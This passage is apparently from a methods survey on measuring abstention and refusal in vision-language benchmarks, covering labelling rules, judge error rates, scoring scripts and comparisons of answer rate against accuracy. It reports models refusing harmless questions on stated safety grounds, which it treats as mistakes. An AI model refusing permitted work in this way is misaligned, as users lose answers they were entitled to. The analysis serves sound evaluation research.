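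Policy refusals matter most for photographs of people. Zhou and colleagues left the 500 WorldVQA questions about notable people out of their overall scores because several closed models refused so many of them. Moonshot AI does not specify in its card whether the forced scores include these questions. Including them could lower the score of a model that still refused, or add answers from its fallback model. The forced scores are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 47.4% for Gemini-3-pro, even setting aside the change of instruction.

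Forced scores also don't show how a model behaves when it can decline to answer. Kimi K3 scored 51.0%, so it failed on 49.0% of the questions, but a user would want to know how many of those failures it would have replaced with "I don't know". A model that would have declined to answer most of those questions could have the same forced score as one that would have answered them all.

Demanding an answer when the evidence is missing can make a model look much worse than it would in ordinary use. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. With the same instruction, the rate for a version trained with TIDE rose only from 13.9% to 15.6%. Models trained to abstain may therefore keep abstaining even when told to answer, and their scores will understate what they can recognise unless the evaluator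 also reports how many questions they answered.

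## Deciding whether a response counts as an answer

To count how many questions a model answered, an evaluator needs a rule for borderline responses. Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It answers 90 outright, 60 of them correctly, and hedges on the other 10 with phrases such as "possibly a heron". Two of the hedged guesses are right. If hedged guesses count as answers, the model answered all 100 questions with 62% accuracy. If they count as abstentions, it answered 90 questions with 66.7% accuracy.

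### A labelling procedure

An evaluator can settle most cases by taking four steps in a fixed order.

1. Look for technical failures, using the error codes and stop reasons that come with the output as well as the text. If the output is empty, blocked or unreadable, or stops before reaching an answer, record the cause and go no further.
2. Decide whether the response commits to an answer. Ignore hedges and apologies, and look for a claim that someone could mark right or wrong.
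3. Mark each committed answer against the reference, at a level of detail chosen before the test.
4. Record the reason given for each abstention: missing evidence, lack of knowledge, a policy, or none.

Failures come first because a human or model grader will give even an empty text some label. The second step comes before the third because a grader who knows the right answer may count a hedged response as an answer if its guess is right and as an abstention if its guess is wrong. In the example above, that would give 62 right answers out of 92, or 67.4%, which is higher than under either consistent rule. Hiding the reference answer until the third step prevents this.

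The table shows the procedure applied to eight invented responses. The question is "What animal is standing in the water?", the reference answer is "heron", and the prompt includes an instruction to give as much detail as possible.

| No. | Response | Label | Mark or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A grey heron." | Committed answer | Right |
| 2 | "I cannot be sure, but it is a heron." | Committed answer | Right |
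| 3 | "A bird." | Committed answer | Wrong (true but too general) |
| 4 | "Its head is outside the frame, so I can't tell." | Abstention | Missing evidence |
| 5 | "I don't know." | Abstention | None given |
| 6 | "This looks like a private garden, so I can't comment on it." | Abstention (policy refusal) | Privacy |
| 7 | "I can't identify the animal, but it is probably a stork." | Committed answer (mixed) | Wrong |
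| 8 | "The long neck and grey wings suggest that this is a" | Technical failure | Cut off at the length limit |

Response 7 contains both a refusal and a guess. Its label depends on the guess, because a user may act on it. Response 8 breaks off just before the word "heron" and would be a committed answer if it included that word.

"A bird" is the hardest case. It makes a claim that could be false, since the animal might have been a deer, but it doesn't give the detail that the prompt requested. Zhou and colleagues mark such answers as incorrect in WorldVQA, so "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise. This seems fair in their test, because the prompt asks for as much detail as possible, and without the rule a model could avoid errors by staying vague. A lenient grader following the instructions in *Cortex* might instead consider "a bird" too vague to count as an attempt. The choice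 matters most for WorldVQA's nature and culture questions, where models often gave only general names such as "flower". If evaluators record "true but too general" separately, readers can recalculate the results under either rule.

Answers more detailed than the reference cause the opposite problem. WorldVQA's judge, a language model, accepts them if they don't contradict the reference. For example, its instructions count a response that suggests a tornado or a powerful hurricane as correct when the reference is "high winds". The judge receives the question, the response and the reference but not the image, so it can't check whether the extra detail is true. If the reference were "heron", it would accept "a grey heron" for a photograph of a purple heron.

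### Four labels and a flag for mixed responses

For the October 2026 experiments on refusal instructions described earlier, Suresh and colleagues sorted every response into one of four groups.

| Label | What the response does |
|---|---|
| Attempted answer | Gives or commits to an answer, even if it hedges or also contains refusal language |
| Evidence-based refusal | Withholds an answer because the image holds too little evidence, the question has a false premise or an unclear reference, or nothing visible could support the judgement requested |
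| Safety-based refusal | Withholds an answer because the request is unsafe, illegal or otherwise disallowed |
| Generic refusal | Withholds an answer without clearly giving either kind of reason |

A separate flag marks *mixed* responses, which contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer.

Recording the reason for each refusal can reveal changes that the total refusal rate doesn't show. Adding the safety instruction after the question barely changed the share of questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused. But evidence-based refusals fell from 24.4% to 19.4% of responses, safety-based refusals rose from zero to 2.4%, and mixed responses rose from 2.4% to 9.1%. All the questions were harmless, so the safety-based refusals were mistakes. In the untrained models, they appeared only with the safety instruction.

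The label records the reason stated in a response, which may not be what caused the refusal. A model trained on thousands of refusals that mention missing evidence could give that reason without checking the image.

For general use, the scheme would need two more labels, one for lack of knowledge and one for technical failure, which none of the four existing labels covers. "I don't recognise this flower" would currently count as a generic refusal, because it gives neither the image nor a rule as the reason. That matters little in this study, where every question is unanswerable, but on answerable questions it would group responses that admit a lack of knowledge with refusals that give no reason.

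The flag for mixed responses is also not fully consistent with the labels. By definition, a response that contains both an attempt and a refusal is an attempted answer. But after supervised fine-tuning, InternVL3-2B refused 87.7% of the questions when given no instruction and 99.7% when the evidence instruction came first, and 30.8% of its responses in one of these two conditions were mixed. At most 12.3% of the responses in either condition were labeled attempted answers, so at least 18.5% in that condition contained an attempt but were counted as refusals. If the 30.8% belongs to the condition without an instruction, refusals with no attempt could make up as little as 56.9% of the responses there. Suresh and colleagues found the same main effects when they repeated their comparisons without the mixed responses, so training did increase refusals, though the size of the increase is less certain.

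### Indirect refusals and expressions of doubt

In MoHoBench, Zhu and colleagues count both explicit refusals, which state that the model can't answer, and implicit ones, which use indirect language such as "This is a complex question..." and never reach a definite answer. Implicit refusals were especially common for subjective and philosophical questions, where a model may describe several points of view without choosing one.

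Counting implicit refusals is consistent with treating any response that withholds an answer as an abstention. But the grader has to read the whole response, because it can open with "This is a complex question" and still end with a firm conclusion. The refusal rate also combines explicit and implicit refusals, although users who would understand "I can't answer this" may not realise that three paragraphs of general remarks contain no answer. Reporting the two kinds separately would show which one a model gives more often.

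Asadi and colleagues used a different criterion in their missing-image test, counting any sign of uncertainty as acknowledging the problem. Their prompt for the judge worded the question in two ways. The first version covered missing images and any lack of confidence, while the second covered only statements that the image was absent or necessary, so a hedged guess meets only the first. The final instruction lists uncertainty as sufficient, so the broader version should apply, but including both makes inconsistent labels more likely.

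The next table shows how three sets of rules would treat the eight responses, judging by their wording alone.

| No. | Response, shortened | Four-label scheme | WorldVQA judge | Missing-image judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey heron | Attempted | Correct | No acknowledgement |
| 2 | Not sure, but a heron | Attempted | Correct | Acknowledgement |
| 3 | A bird | Attempted | Incorrect | No acknowledgement |
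| 4 | Head outside the frame | Evidence-based | Unattempted | Acknowledgement |
| 5 | I don't know | Generic | Unattempted | Acknowledgement |
| 6 | Private garden | Safety-based | Unattempted | No acknowledgement |
| 7 | Can't identify it, probably a stork | Attempted, mixed | Incorrect | Acknowledgement |
| 8 | Cut off | No suitable label | Unattempted | No acknowledgement |

Under the missing-image rules, a model that added "probably" to every invented answer would have a mirage rate of zero, while the four-label scheme would record all of these responses as attempted answers. If no image had been attached, Response 4 would still count as an acknowledgement, even though the head outside the frame would be invented. But read literally, the rules count a privacy refusal or an empty output as a mirage, because it mentions neither doubt nor a missing image.

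Asadi and colleagues grouped responses differently in a second experiment, in which they asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of medical image without attaching one. They counted notices that the image was missing, safety refusals and empty outputs together as "No diagnosis found". This grouping suits their purpose of seeing which diseases the model invented, but readers can't tell how often the model noticed the missing image, because those notices aren't counted separately.

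### Phrase matching and language-model judges

The simplest way to detect abstentions is to search for typical phrases. Madhusudhan and colleagues did this in MM-AQA, checking each response against a broad list of expressions, ignoring case. The method takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, and anyone with the list can check the result. It works best when the prompt specifies the wording, as when MM-AQA's verifier agent had to write exactly "I Don't Know" when it overruled an answer.

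When models can word abstentions freely, phrase matching misses unusual ones, such as "The black box covers the only labelled axis." It can also flag real answers as abstentions, because a model may explain that a value "cannot be determined" from one chart before reading it off another. Searching only the final answer removes most of these false matches, but it doesn't help when "cannot be determined" is an option in a multiple-choice question, because choosing that option is a committed answer.

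The error rate can also vary with the prompt. MM-AQA's standard prompt didn't suggest any wording for an abstention, but the warning about errors told models to say "I Don't Know" if they were unsure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention recall rose a lot with the warning, and some of that rise may have come from abstentions becoming easier to detect. Because the list is broad, this probably doesn't explain most of the increase. Reading a sample of the standard-prompt responses to unanswerable items would show whether it does.

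A language-model judge can recognise an abstention in any wording, sort abstentions by reason, and flag mixed responses. But its labels depend on its instructions and may change when the evaluator switches to a newer judge. Phrase matching therefore suits models that reliably follow a fixed format, while a judge is better for free text if people have checked its labels.

### How accurate the judge has to be

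WorldVQA's judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Zhou and colleagues checked 160 random responses by hand and disagreed with the judge on three, an agreement rate of 98.1%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits percentages close to 100, runs from about 94.6% to 99.4%. The judge could therefore disagree with people on as few as one response in 170 or as many as one in 19.

This check is a weak test of how well the judge recognizes abstentions. The 16 models in the main results left an average of about 3% of questions unattempted, so a sample of 160 responses spread evenly across them would contain only about five abstentions. The judge could have misread two of those five and still agreed with people on 158 of the 160 responses.

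The main results provide better evidence about how often the judge mistakes answers for abstentions. It labelled only 0.1% of Gemini-2.5-pro's responses as unattempted, so it made this mistake on at most about 0.1% of them, though the rate could be higher for models that write differently. The results don't show how many real abstentions it missed.

Zhu and colleagues report 91.43% agreement between their judges and people on questions about 105 images. That figure covers their whole framework, which also scores the reasons given for refusals and the helpfulness of responses, so the accuracy of the refusal label alone could be higher or lower.

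High overall agreement isn't enough when abstentions are rare. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real abstentions that it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

If a model abstains on 2% of questions and the judge detects abstentions with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the measured abstention rate is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0484, or 4.8%. This is more than double the true rate, even though the judge labels 97% of all responses correctly.

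| True abstention rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged responses that are real abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8% | 39% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 78% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 95% |

The distortion is large at a 2% abstention rate because there are 49 other responses for every abstention, so misclassifying even a small share of them produces more false abstentions than real ones. At 40%, the two kinds of error almost cancel out.

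An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The corrected rate here is 0.0184/0.92, or 2%. But it depends heavily on the assumed specificity. Assuming 98% instead of 97% would give a corrected rate of 3.1%, and assuming 96% would give 0.9%. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes a large sample, so the correction is unreliable for rare events.

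Checking the flagged responses by hand is more practical. In the example, 4.84% of responses are flagged and about 39% of those are real abstentions, so the checked rate would be 1.9%. This would leave out only the missed abstentions, which are 0.1% of all responses. Checking takes little work when the label is rare. Gemini-3-pro left 0.6% of about 3,000 WorldVQA questions unattempted, so a person would have to read about 18 responses.

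False abstentions can also raise accuracy on answered questions. Suppose the model in the example gets 60% of its committed answers right, and the judge mistakes only wrong, hedged answers for abstentions. Removing those answers raises the measured accuracy to 61.8%. The bias is larger for models that hedge more often, so it can also affect comparisons between models.

### When software fills in an answer

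In a multiple-choice test, a script usually searches the response for the letter of an option. If it finds none, it may mark the response wrong or pick an option at random. Picking at random credits the model with answers it never gave. If a share u of the responses contain no readable choice and each question has k options, this raises the expected accuracy by u/k. With four options and no readable choice in 20% of responses, the increase is 0.20/4, or 5 percentage points.

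Suppose a model receives 1,000 four-option questions, answers 800 and gets 600 right. Its overall accuracy is 60%, and its accuracy on answered questions is 75%. If the scorer replaces the 200 non-answers with random choices, the model's expected score rises to 65%, and it appears to have answered every question. A second model that answered all 1,000 questions and got 640 right would score 64% and rank lower, although it gave 40 more right answers. The random choices also add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, so scoring the same responses twice could change the result by a point.

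The bonus is the same whether the answer is missing because the model abstained, refused on privacy grounds or returned an empty output. A script that always falls back on the first option also gives a bonus, but its size depends on how often the first option is correct.

Scripts can also find answers that aren't there. A script that looks for the first standalone capital letter from A to D would read "A clearer photograph would help" as a choice of option A. Suresh and colleagues used the same script for every version of a model when they measured accuracy on MMMU before and after training. Even with the same script, if it picks an option at random when it can't read a response, a version with more unreadable responses gains more correct answers by chance.

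A response that the script can't read may still be clear to a person. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, "xhigh", often answered in free-form prose on a multiple-choice test about long texts. The researchers reported its results at a lower setting, where it kept to the format. A readable answer in the wrong format is still a committed answer, so they could also have had a person or a judge match the prose to the options.

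### Failed outputs scored as wrong answers

Kimi K2.5's developers tested GPT-5.2 at the "xhigh" setting on images and video. It returned no output on about 10% of the items, even after three retries. The developers scored these failures as incorrect and noted that GPT-5.2's results may therefore be lower bounds.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), marks the scores that the company measured itself. If exactly 10% of GPT-5.2's outputs failed in each of the tests below, its score without failures would be between the published figure, if it had answered all the failed items incorrectly, and 10 points higher, if it had answered them all correctly.

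| Test | GPT-5.2, published (%) | GPT-5.2, possible range (%) | Kimi K2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 82.8 | 82.8–92.8 | 90.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) | 79.5 | 79.5–89.5 | 78.5 |
| SimpleVQA | 55.8 | 55.8–65.8 | 71.2 |

Kimi K2.5 stays ahead on SimpleVQA and GPT-5.2 on MMMU-Pro, regardless of how many of the failed items each model would have answered correctly. Failures could account for the entire published gap of 7.3 points on MathVista. The true failure rate probably differed between tests, so the ranges are approximate.

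Giving no credit for failures is reasonable when measuring overall accuracy, since a user who receives nothing has not received a right answer. But counting failures as wrong answers overstates the risk. On MathVista, 17.2% of GPT-5.2's results count as incorrect. If it failed to respond to 10% of all questions, it gave wrong answers to only 7.2%, and its risk was 7.2/90, or 8.0%. A failure also differs from a wrong answer because the user can see that something has gone wrong and try again.

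Other rules would have treated the same outputs differently. An empty response would count as unattempted under the instructions for WorldVQA's judge, because it neither agrees with the reference answer nor contradicts it. Moonshot AI developed both evaluations.

The cause of a failure also matters. Moonshot AI says the GPT-5.2 service was unstable, so some of the missing outputs may reflect the service more than the model. Settings can cause failures too. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images and set GPT-5's reasoning effort to high, the model sometimes got stuck in reasoning loops until it reached the length limit. They lowered the effort to medium for those runs but kept it high for the runs with images. In tests on some of the datasets, the lower setting made no significant difference to accuracy. Without such a check, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a drop in accuracy came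 from removing the images or from lowering the effort.

Evaluators should retry a request only if they classed its output as a technical failure in the first step. Retrying a request that returned nothing gives the model a fair chance to respond, but retrying after an "I don't know" gives it extra chances to guess, which raises its answer rate.

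## Calculating the rates and comparing models

Once every response has a label, an evaluator can calculate all the rates from a few counts. A test with only answerable questions needs three: right answers (C), wrong answers (E) and questions not attempted (M). Technical failures need either a fourth count or a note on which of the three includes them. With N = C + E + M total questions, the answer rate is (C + E)/N, accuracy on answered questions is C/(C + E), and overall accuracy is C/N.

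The share of all questions answered incorrectly, E/N, is also worth calculating, because the model that does better on one of these figures can do worse on another.

### A reversal in SimpleVQA

Cheng and colleagues assembled SimpleVQA from five existing tests and from web searches, with 1,012 questions in Chinese and 1,013 in English. One asks what year the person in the image was born, so the model has to recognise the person and know the date. Two annotators checked each question. The researchers then tested the candidate questions on four models and dropped the 1,108 that all four answered correctly.

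The table compares an open model, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, with Doubao-vision-pro-128k. The counts come from the published percentages, so Doubao's may be off by one.

| | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | Doubao-vision-pro-128k |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 920 (45.4%) | 804 (39.7%) |
| Wrong | 985 (48.6%) | 800 (39.5%) |
| Not attempted | 120 (5.9%) | 421 (20.8%) |
| Answer rate | 1,905/2,025 = 94.1% | 1,604/2,025 = 79.2% |
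| Accuracy on answered questions | 920/1,905 = 48.3% | 804/1,604 = 50.1% |

InternVL's overall accuracy is 5.7 points higher than Doubao's, but Doubao's accuracy on answered questions is 1.8 points higher. InternVL answered 301 more questions than Doubao, with 116 more right answers and 185 more wrong ones.

Doubao's lead of 1.8 points is much less certain than InternVL's lead of 5.7. With this many answers, two equally accurate models would typically differ by about 1.7 points by chance, so Doubao's lead is weak evidence, while InternVL's is more than three times the typical chance difference. The filter may also have put Doubao at a slight disadvantage, because one of the four models used to find easy questions was a Doubao model. The filter dropped only questions that this model had answered correctly, and InternVL would probably have got a few of them wrong.

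A side experiment shows a more extreme reversal. Cheng and colleagues gave eight models the questions without the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 9.2% of them, and it had the highest accuracy on answered questions (21.9%) but the lowest overall accuracy (2.0%). DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall accuracy (10.1%), but it gave wrong answers to 53.6% of the questions, compared with Claude's 7.2%. A ranking by overall accuracy would put DeepSeek-R1 first for guessing successfully on questions that nobody should expect to answer without the images.

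### Answer rate and answer accuracy in MM-SAP

Whitehead and colleagues had reported coverage and risk for VQA in 2022, but they set the thresholds themselves. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *MM-SAP*, reported an "Answer Rate" and an "Answer Accuracy" for thirteen multimodal models that decided for themselves when to decline. Every question was multiple-choice, with a refusal among its five options. The researchers ran each model five times with the options in a different order and averaged the results. These are three of the models on KnowVisQA, a part of the benchmark with 350 questions about things such as brands, landmarks and animals:

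| Model | Answer rate (%) | Accuracy on answered questions (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 96.9 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 96.9 | 74.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4V | 83.8 | 75.9 | 63.6 |

GPT-4V beat Qwen-VL-Plus by almost two points on answered questions and lost by eight overall. To find out what it had withheld, Wang and colleagues removed the refusal option and made it choose. GPT-4V had refused an average of 56.6 questions, and it now got 26.2% of those right. (The paper's formula divides by all 350 questions, but its figures make sense only as shares of the refused ones.)

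Wang and colleagues count these as questions the model could have answered without guessing. But with four options left, blind guessing would get 25% right, so GPT-4V may have had to guess on almost all of them. InfMLLM-7b, a small open model, got 42.5% of its refused questions right, which suggests that it could have answered some of them without guessing, though it refused only 25 questions on average.

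Including the forced choices raises GPT-4V's overall accuracy to 63.6 + 16.2 × 0.262, or 67.8%, still below the 71.7% that Qwen-VL-Plus scored without any forced choices. GPT-4V was more accurate on the questions it answered because it skipped those on which it would have had to guess.

### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 on WorldVQA

Zhou and colleagues designed WorldVQA to test recognition alone. Its questions need no calculation, reading or facts beyond the name of what the picture shows. By contrast, a wrong answer to SimpleVQA's birth-year question could come from a failure to recognise the person or a failure to recall the date.

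Ten annotators collected the questions. To make memorised answers less likely, the researchers discarded images that closely matched ones in two large public collections often used for training, and replaced them with screenshots from videos. They also tried every question on five leading models, dropped those that all five got right, and removed some of the remaining easy ones. Of the final questions, 28% were ones that none of the five models got right. Accuracies on this test are therefore low partly by design, and frequent abstention may be reasonable.

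The main results cover about 3,000 questions and exclude the category on notable people. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.1 on overall accuracy (28.0% to 24.5%) but was barely more accurate on answered questions (29.5% to 29.3%). GPT-5.2 gave about 105 more right answers and about 220 more wrong ones.

An evaluator can estimate how much of the 3.5-point gap comes from GPT-5.1's lower answer rate. If GPT-5.1 had answered 94.6% of the questions, as GPT-5.2 did, and kept its accuracy of 29.3%, it would have scored 27.7%. The difference in answer rates would then account for 3.2 of the 3.5 points.

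Published scores do not always allow this calculation. *ReVision* (November 2026), which covers visual questions that need reasoning and tools, gives one point for a correct WorldVQA answer and none for anything else, so abstentions and errors count the same. However, its scoring procedure keeps the judge's label for each response, and those labels are enough to report the answer rate too.

### Why accuracy on answered questions is not like for like

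The estimate for GPT-5.1 assumes that the model would do as well on the extra questions as on those it answered. But a model that skips hard questions is tested on an easier set than one that answers everything.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats withheld answers as missing data. Its *counterfactual score* is what a model would get if it could not abstain, like the forced score calculated earlier for GPT-5.1. This score equals accuracy on answered questions only if the withheld answers would be just as accurate, which is true on average when a model skips questions at random. If a model is more likely to skip questions it would get wrong, its accuracy on answered questions is higher than its accuracy would be on the whole test.

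SimpleVQA, by Cheng and colleagues, offers direct evidence because it also reports results by language. Dividing overall accuracy by accuracy on answered questions gives the answer rates.

| Questions | Doubao: answer rate / accuracy on answered (%) | InternVL: answer rate / accuracy on answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 90.6 / 56.4 | 94.5 / 54.7 |
| English | 68.2 / 41.8 | 93.8 / 41.8 |

Both models did much better on the Chinese questions. InternVL answered questions in the two languages at about the same rate, but Doubao skipped nearly a third of the English questions, so 57% of its answers were to Chinese ones. The two models were equally accurate on the English questions that each answered.

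Giving the two languages equal weight removes this effect. Doubao's accuracy on answered questions falls from 50.1% to 49.1% while InternVL's stays at 48.3%, which closes about half of the gap. The same adjustment works for any grouping the evaluator recorded, such as topic or difficulty. It can't correct for which questions a model chooses to answer within a group, and Doubao may also have skipped the harder questions in each language.

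### Comparing the same questions

A more direct remedy is to compare two models only on questions that both answered. In this invented example, Model A answers all 1,000 questions and Model B answers 700.

| Questions | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by both (700) | 490 (70%) | 455 (65%) |
| Answered by A only (300) | 90 (30%) | – |
| All that the model answered | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 455 of 700 (65%) |

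Model B's accuracy is 7 points higher when each model is scored on all the questions it answered, but Model A's is 5 points higher on the questions both models answered. Model A's average is lower only because it includes 300 hard questions that Model B skipped.

The shared questions are easier than the full test, so neither 70% nor 65% describes how the models would do on all of it. The shared questions also leave out the 300 on which the models behaved most differently, where Model A gave 90 right answers and 210 wrong ones. With ten models, there may be few questions that all of them answered. Reports should therefore include the middle row of the table alongside the first.

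Comparing two models on the questions they both answered requires the label of every response, because the models' totals give only a range for the number of those questions. GPT-5.2 answered 94.6% of the WorldVQA questions and GPT-5.1 answered 83.7%, so the share that both answered is between 78.3% (94.6 + 83.7 − 100) and 83.7%.

With each response available, researchers can also estimate uncertainty better. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), a paper on text questions, uses a paired bootstrap. A program draws a random sample of the test questions, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between two methods' results on that sample. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains most of the differences. Both methods get the same questions in each draw, so a draw with many hard questions affects both. To compare accuracy on answered questions,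 the program must recount those questions in every draw, because the denominator changes. This accuracy is undefined for a method that never answers, because the calculation would divide by zero.

### Comparing at the same answer rate

If a model supplies a confidence score, the evaluator can also match its answer rate to another model's, as described earlier. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* gives an example in which one model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but the second has higher overall accuracy, at 72% compared with 4.95%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5%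 of answers.

Doubao's higher accuracy on the SimpleVQA questions it answered doesn't show that it would be more accurate than InternVL if both answered equally often. To match Doubao's answer rate, InternVL would have to withhold 301 of its 1,905 answers. Withholding them at random would remove about 145 right answers and leave 775, fewer than Doubao's 804. For InternVL to keep at least 804, at least 185 of the 301 withheld answers (61%) would have to be wrong. Since 52% of all its answers were wrong, even a modestly informative confidence score might be enough to select them.

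Matching the rates still leaves two possible reasons for a lower risk: a model may give better answers, or it may be better at choosing which to withhold. The same paper separates them when researchers know how a model answered before it learned to abstain:

wrong answers left = wrong answers before − (answers corrected − answers spoiled) − wrong answers withheld.

Suppose a model starts with 40 wrong answers to 100 questions. After training, it corrects 6 of them, gets 2 wrong that it had got right, and abstains on 20 other questions, 15 of which it had got wrong. That leaves 40 − 6 + 2 − 15 = 21 wrong answers among 80, a risk of 26%.

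The researchers applied this to TruthRL, a method that trains language models to abstain, in nine combinations of model and text test. On average, the untrained model had got 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL model declined to answer wrong. When the best confidence score was used to decide which questions the untrained models should decline, at the same answer rates, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more right answers, so someone who compared only the risks could easily have concluded that it was better at choosing when to abstain.

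### Bounds and forced answers

Without confidence scores or individual responses, published totals still limit how well a model could do if it had to answer everything, as the earlier calculation for GPT-5.1 showed. These are some of the main WorldVQA results with the same bounds added, again assuming that the answers already given would stay the same:

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Not attempted (%) | Accuracy on answered questions (%) | Possible accuracy if forced to answer (%) |
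|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 47.4 | 0.6 | 47.7 | 47.4–48.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 47.3 | 46.3–48.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 36.9 | 0.1 | 36.9 | 36.9–37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 | 3.4 | 38.1 | 36.8–40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 29.5 | 28.0–33.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 24.5–40.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 21.8 | 20.0–28.0 |

The width of each range is the share of questions the model skipped, so the bounds are most useful for models that rarely abstain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.1 points below Gemini-2.5-pro, but it would close that gap if it answered about 3% of its skipped questions correctly. Their order therefore depends almost entirely on how the scoring treats abstentions.

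GPT-5.1's range is too wide to rank it against GPT-5.2, but it narrows under the mild assumption that a model is no more accurate on the questions it skips than on those it answers. The upper bound is then the model's accuracy on answered questions, which gives 24.5–29.3% for GPT-5.1 and 28.0–29.5% for GPT-5.2. To match GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 would have to get at least 21.5% (3.5/16.3) of its skipped questions right, even if GPT-5.2 got none of its own right. If GPT-5.2 got 10% of its skipped questions right, GPT-5.1 would need about 25%. GPT-5.1 could therefore match GPT-5.2 only if the questions it skipped were not much harder for it than the rest, and difficulty would then do little to explain why it skipped them.

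Forcing the model to answer gives a measurement instead of bounds. Demanding an answer to every question, as Moonshot AI did in its later WorldVQA scores, may also change the answers that the model would have given anyway. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its tests on text questions by first letting the model answer or abstain, then asking for a best guess only where it abstained. From the two rounds, it calculates the share of errors that the model withheld by abstaining and the share of right answers that it kept. The two shares add up to 1 on average if the model abstains at random, and to 2 if it withholds every error and nothing else.

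The table compares two methods tested with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. One instructs the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and the other applies a threshold to the model's stated confidence.

| Method | Answer rate (%) | Risk (%) | Errors intercepted (%) | Right answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 29.0 | 22.0 | 87.7 | 46.8 |
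| Confidence threshold | 56.4 | 32.3 | 66.0 | 82.2 |

The instruction produced the lower risk but withheld more than half of the right answers. These figures imply that about 36% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 19% for the threshold. The threshold was therefore better at picking out errors, although comparing only the risks would favor the instruction.

I-CALM, the researchers' own method, combines stated confidence, announced rewards for each outcome and a list of honesty principles. At the same answer rate, its risk for GPT-5 mini (35.5%) was slightly higher than the threshold's, but it did better on average across the three models tested.

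Choe and colleagues try to estimate the missing accuracy without forcing any answers. In their example, a customer has to judge a company's paid image classifier, which always answers, from the free version, which abstains on some pictures. They prove that this is impossible if the classifier always abstains on certain inputs, because it could do arbitrarily badly on them. If it abstains with some probability instead, the answers it gives can be used to estimate its accuracy on those it withholds. For instance, if it answers only a fifth of the time on a certain kind of picture, each of those answers would count five times.

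This method requires a model that varies from run to run, as language models often do. It also requires that, for a given question, the decision to abstain be unrelated to whether the answer would be right. A model that drafts a different answer each time may reply only when the draft looks plausible, and the answers it gives would then be more accurate than those it withholds, even on the same question. Asking the model for its best guess is safer when the evaluator can do so.

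Whether high accuracy on withheld answers is good depends on the purpose. Choe and colleagues reward it because their customer may end up using those answers. They contrast this with an earlier measure by Condessa and colleagues, which rewards a classifier when its withheld answers are wrong, because then it did not abstain needlessly.

### Outcome tables for mixed sets

If some questions are unanswerable, the three counts are no longer enough, because an abstention is right on one kind of question and may be a lost answer on the other. The evaluator has to count the outcomes separately for each kind. Here are two invented models on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions:

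| Outcome | Model P: answerable | Model P: unanswerable | Model Q: answerable | Model Q: unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 400 | – | 300 | – |
| Wrong answer | 75 | 350 | 50 | 50 |
| Abstention | 25 | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| Technical failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cells marked with a dash are empty because any specific answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. Abstention recall is 150/500, or 30%, for Model P and 450/500, or 90%, for Model Q. The over-abstention rate is 5% for Model P and 30% for Model Q. *Abstention precision* is the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. It is 150/175, or 86%, for Model P and 450/600, or 75%, for Model Q.

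Huh and colleagues calculated precision and recall on their 600 VizWiz questions, 230 of which crowd workers had marked unanswerable. They counted a response as an abstention if any sentence in it expressed an inability to answer, so some abstentions also contain a guess. The counts below are derived from the published rates. A decision is correct if the model answers an answerable question, even if its answer is wrong, or abstains on an unanswerable one.

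| Model and prompt | Abstained: unanswerable | Abstained: answerable | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 0 of 230 | 0 of 370 | – | 0 | 62 |
| Always abstain | 230 | 370 | 38 | 100 | 38 |
| Gemini, standard | 32 | 9 | 78 | 14 | 66 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, standard | 97 | 41 | 70 | 42 | 71 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, told to abstain | 193 | 109 | 64 | 84 | 76 |
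| LLaVA, told to abstain | 170 | 73 | 70 | 74 | 78 |

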